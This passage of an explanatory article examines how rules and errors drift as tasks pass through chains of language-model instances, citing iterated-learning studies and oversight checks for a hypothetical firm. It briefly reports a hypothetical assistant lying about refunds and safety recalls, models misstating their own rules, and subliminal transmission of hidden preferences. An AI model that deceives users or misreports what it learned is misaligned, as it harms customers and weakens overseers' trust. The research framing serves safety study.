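| Always picks the likelier rule, then writes three | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
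| Forwards the first three examples unchanged | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

More examples slow the loss but don't stop it. However, Chazelle and Wang proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) that a chain can sustain itself if each learner gets slightly more training than the one before. When every instance picks the likelier rule, the habit eventually falls to about 0.4%, well below its prior. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for learners that choose this way also depends on how noisy the data is and how much the rules overlap.

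Forwarding works because every instance reads the same evidence. It doesn't undo the uncertainty of the first passing, but it adds no more.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every new example distinguishes between the two rules. An instance that has inferred the convention has no reason to write about repeat customers. If it writes only about thawing freezers and wrong addresses, the next instance is back at 0.05 after one pass.

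In the earlier scheme with 84 calls, the 64 workers at the lowest level are three handoffs from the lead instance. If every sender wrote three new examples, about 32 of these workers would infer the habit on average. If every sender forwarded the lead's original examples, the average would be about 50, but all 64 workers would depend on the same three labels. About 62 would infer the habit if all three labels fit it, but only about 21 would if one didn't. The firm should therefore check the original examples before anyone forwards them.

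### Does this happen with language models?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains with GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many of the next 100 flips would be heads. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the estimated bias and gave GPT-4 the new results. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, starting from coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. By the end, most estimates were close to 0 or 100.

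Similar chains with GPT-4 covered subjects such as men's lifespans, the length of poems and baking times for cakes. The chains settled after 1 to 11 rounds, and the most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. The main exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

The coin result has another possible explanation. Suppose a model has no preference for extreme coins and repeats the share of heads it has just seen. Sooner or later, ten flips will all come up the same by chance, and from then on every set will. So a chain that ends at an extreme may not reflect the model's prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses the same kind of task to examine whether models sample their answers, as the method assumes, or choose them deterministically.

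Zhu and Griffiths also tested one of the recovered priors by using it to predict separate judgements that GPT-4 made about causes and effects. The recovered prior did slightly better than a uniform prior on three of four measures, which is some evidence that the chains revealed real expectations.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a proof by Ren and colleagues that Griffiths and Kalish's result also holds for language models if in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Falck and colleagues' tests suggest that in-context learning often isn't. In Zhu and Griffiths' experiment, a program also wrote the data for each round.

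### Retelling and copying

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested chains of 50 model instances. Each instance received the previous one's text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers used six models and 20 human-written starting texts, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was.

To find out whether different texts moved towards the same point, they fitted a line to each property:

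final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach the value I ÷ (1 − s), called an attractor, whose strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose I is 300 characters and s is 0.4. After one chain, a text of 1,000 characters ends up at 700 (300 + 0.4 × 1,000), and one of 200 ends up at 380. After repeated chains, both approach 500.

The attractors were weakest when the models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. They were also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and nearly all texts soon became harmless. Results after a single retelling could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one retelling, but after nine, Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

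Writing new examples of a task is more like taking inspiration from a text than rephrasing it, so instances that write their own examples may be especially likely to drift. But Perez and colleagues measured general properties of stories and other texts, and did not test whether a rule survived being passed on.

Models can copy accurately when instructed to. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work briefs containing 12 facts each through six instances, which had to pass on the complete brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested, and all of them survived when the model was told to write ordinary prose but keep names, numbers and codes unchanged. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61% to 82% survived.

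Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains, and the wrong name remained three steps later in 83 to 100% of them, depending on the format. The later instances had no access to the right name, so only a comparison with the original brief could have caught the error.

The losses were far greater when instances had to choose what to pass on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a news article with the next instance. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while quotations, hedges and supporting figures tended to disappear. A firm that wants examples to arrive intact should therefore have a program copy them, or at least tell each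 instance to copy them word for word.

### Notes written from notes

An instance may also have to pass on a task it only partly understands. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games. Each game had hidden rules that fit into 300 characters, and agents that received the rules nearly always won. Either a single agent played eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents each played once and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The layout changed with each attempt, so a note was useful only if it stated something general.

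All six models learned less in the chain. To find out why, Liu varied what the writer of each note could read and what the next player received. The table shows scores out of five for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in the last four attempts, on the ten games where the chain had lowered its scores the most.

| What the player had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
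| A note based on the record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier attempts | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier attempts | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all the earlier games itself. Most of the loss came from writing notes from other notes. Choosing the ten games with the biggest losses probably exaggerates the effect, because some of those chains may have been unlucky. But across all 56 games, writing notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

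The cause differs from the one in Griffiths and Kalish's chain. GPT-6.1-Sol's next note kept a correctly stated fact 89% of the time but supplied a missing one only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several attempts, and an agent with one attempt and a short note can't do that. Asking for a better note, such as a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, didn't solve the problem.

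For the firm, this is a strong reason to pass on the clerks' decisions even when the lead instance has written a rule. One polite reminder marked "urgent" may look like a mistake, but a later instance that sees five can work out the habit. It can't do that if an earlier instance left them out of its summary.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), models invented languages while working together, and newcomers learned them from records of their use. Llama 3.3 70B showed no ability to develop its own language, but it partly learned languages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had developed. It did better with longer records, although its average success was low.

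Researchers who study human culture disagree about whether showing is enough for knowledge to build up over generations. Beppu and Griffiths claim that people must also communicate their beliefs. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, accepts that this speeds up the process but argues that if it were always necessary, people could never have acquired the ability to communicate beliefs. In the firm's chain, telling would help because once an instance has written "Customers who have written before go first," the others can copy the sentence instead of inferring the rule again.

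### What examples add without anyone asking

A set of examples may suggest a broader rule than its author intended. According to Camassa and Shiller, Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that a few examples can lead a model to adopt a broadly misaligned persona, one that behaves badly in general. The Bayesian account may explain this. Suppose a firm's examples show an assistant inventing reasons to refuse refunds. The examples fit the narrow rule "lie about refunds", but they also fit "behave like a dishonest assistant". An instance that infers the broader rule may also lie about safety recalls.

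A person who reads those examples can at least see the lies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) found, which is much harder to see. For instance, they told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second model sometimes took on the preference and named the cat as its favourite animal.

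The effect varies in strength. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces could also pass through numbers from an unrelated visual task. More training examples could strengthen the effect, but it varied with the model, the preference and how the first model generated the numbers.

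In all these experiments, training changed the second model's weights. A prompt doesn't do that, so the experiments don't show that a sub-worker would pick up a hidden preference from examples in its brief. The risk is more direct if a developer saves the sub-workers' output and later trains a model on it. Checking each saved answer for mistakes wouldn't be enough then.

### Which is easier to check?

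The best argument for instructions is that an overseer can object to a rule before anyone follows it. Suppose the lead instance wrongly concludes that business customers go first. A manager would spot this in a written rule, but could easily miss it in 16 examples drawn from the clerks' real decisions, all correctly labelled, in which every urgent complaint happens to come from a business.

But the receiver may not follow an approved instruction, since examples elsewhere in the prompt may override it, as they did in Camassa and Shiller's tests. Polished wording can also make it harder to notice what earlier instances left out. People in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments rated text that had passed through 100 instances as more credible than the original, even though they remembered fewer facts after reading it. If the clerks' rule began as "repeat customers usually go first, except about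 invoices", a manager might approve a polished version without the exception.

Examples are useful because an overseer can check them without trusting the sender's account of what it has learned. Models often misstate the rules they use, and agents that wrote their own skill files sometimes presented errors as facts. A program can compare each copied complaint with the firm's archive. The examples may also contain evidence for a rule the sender missed, as the full records did in Liu's games.

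The overseer still has to find out what the examples suggest as a group. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested a way to do this for training data made up of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A selection program had kept the pairs that best matched a hidden instruction, and this selection created the bias. A method called SALVE searched for a prompt that put the hidden effect into words. Another model read this prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model's behaviour.

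For almost all the models tested, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that often led to a correct guess. This is encouraging, but a real overseer wouldn't know which search, or which of the five guesses, to trust.

The firm could start with a simpler check, comparing the lead's 16 complaints with a random sample from the archive and counting how many of the urgent ones in each come from businesses. A large difference would suggest that the lead's selection was misleading. But this works only for features that somebody thinks to count. The firm could also ask the lead for a written rule to go with its examples, and investigate any disagreement between the two. Even if they agree, both may be wrong, because the same instance chose the examples and wrote the rule.
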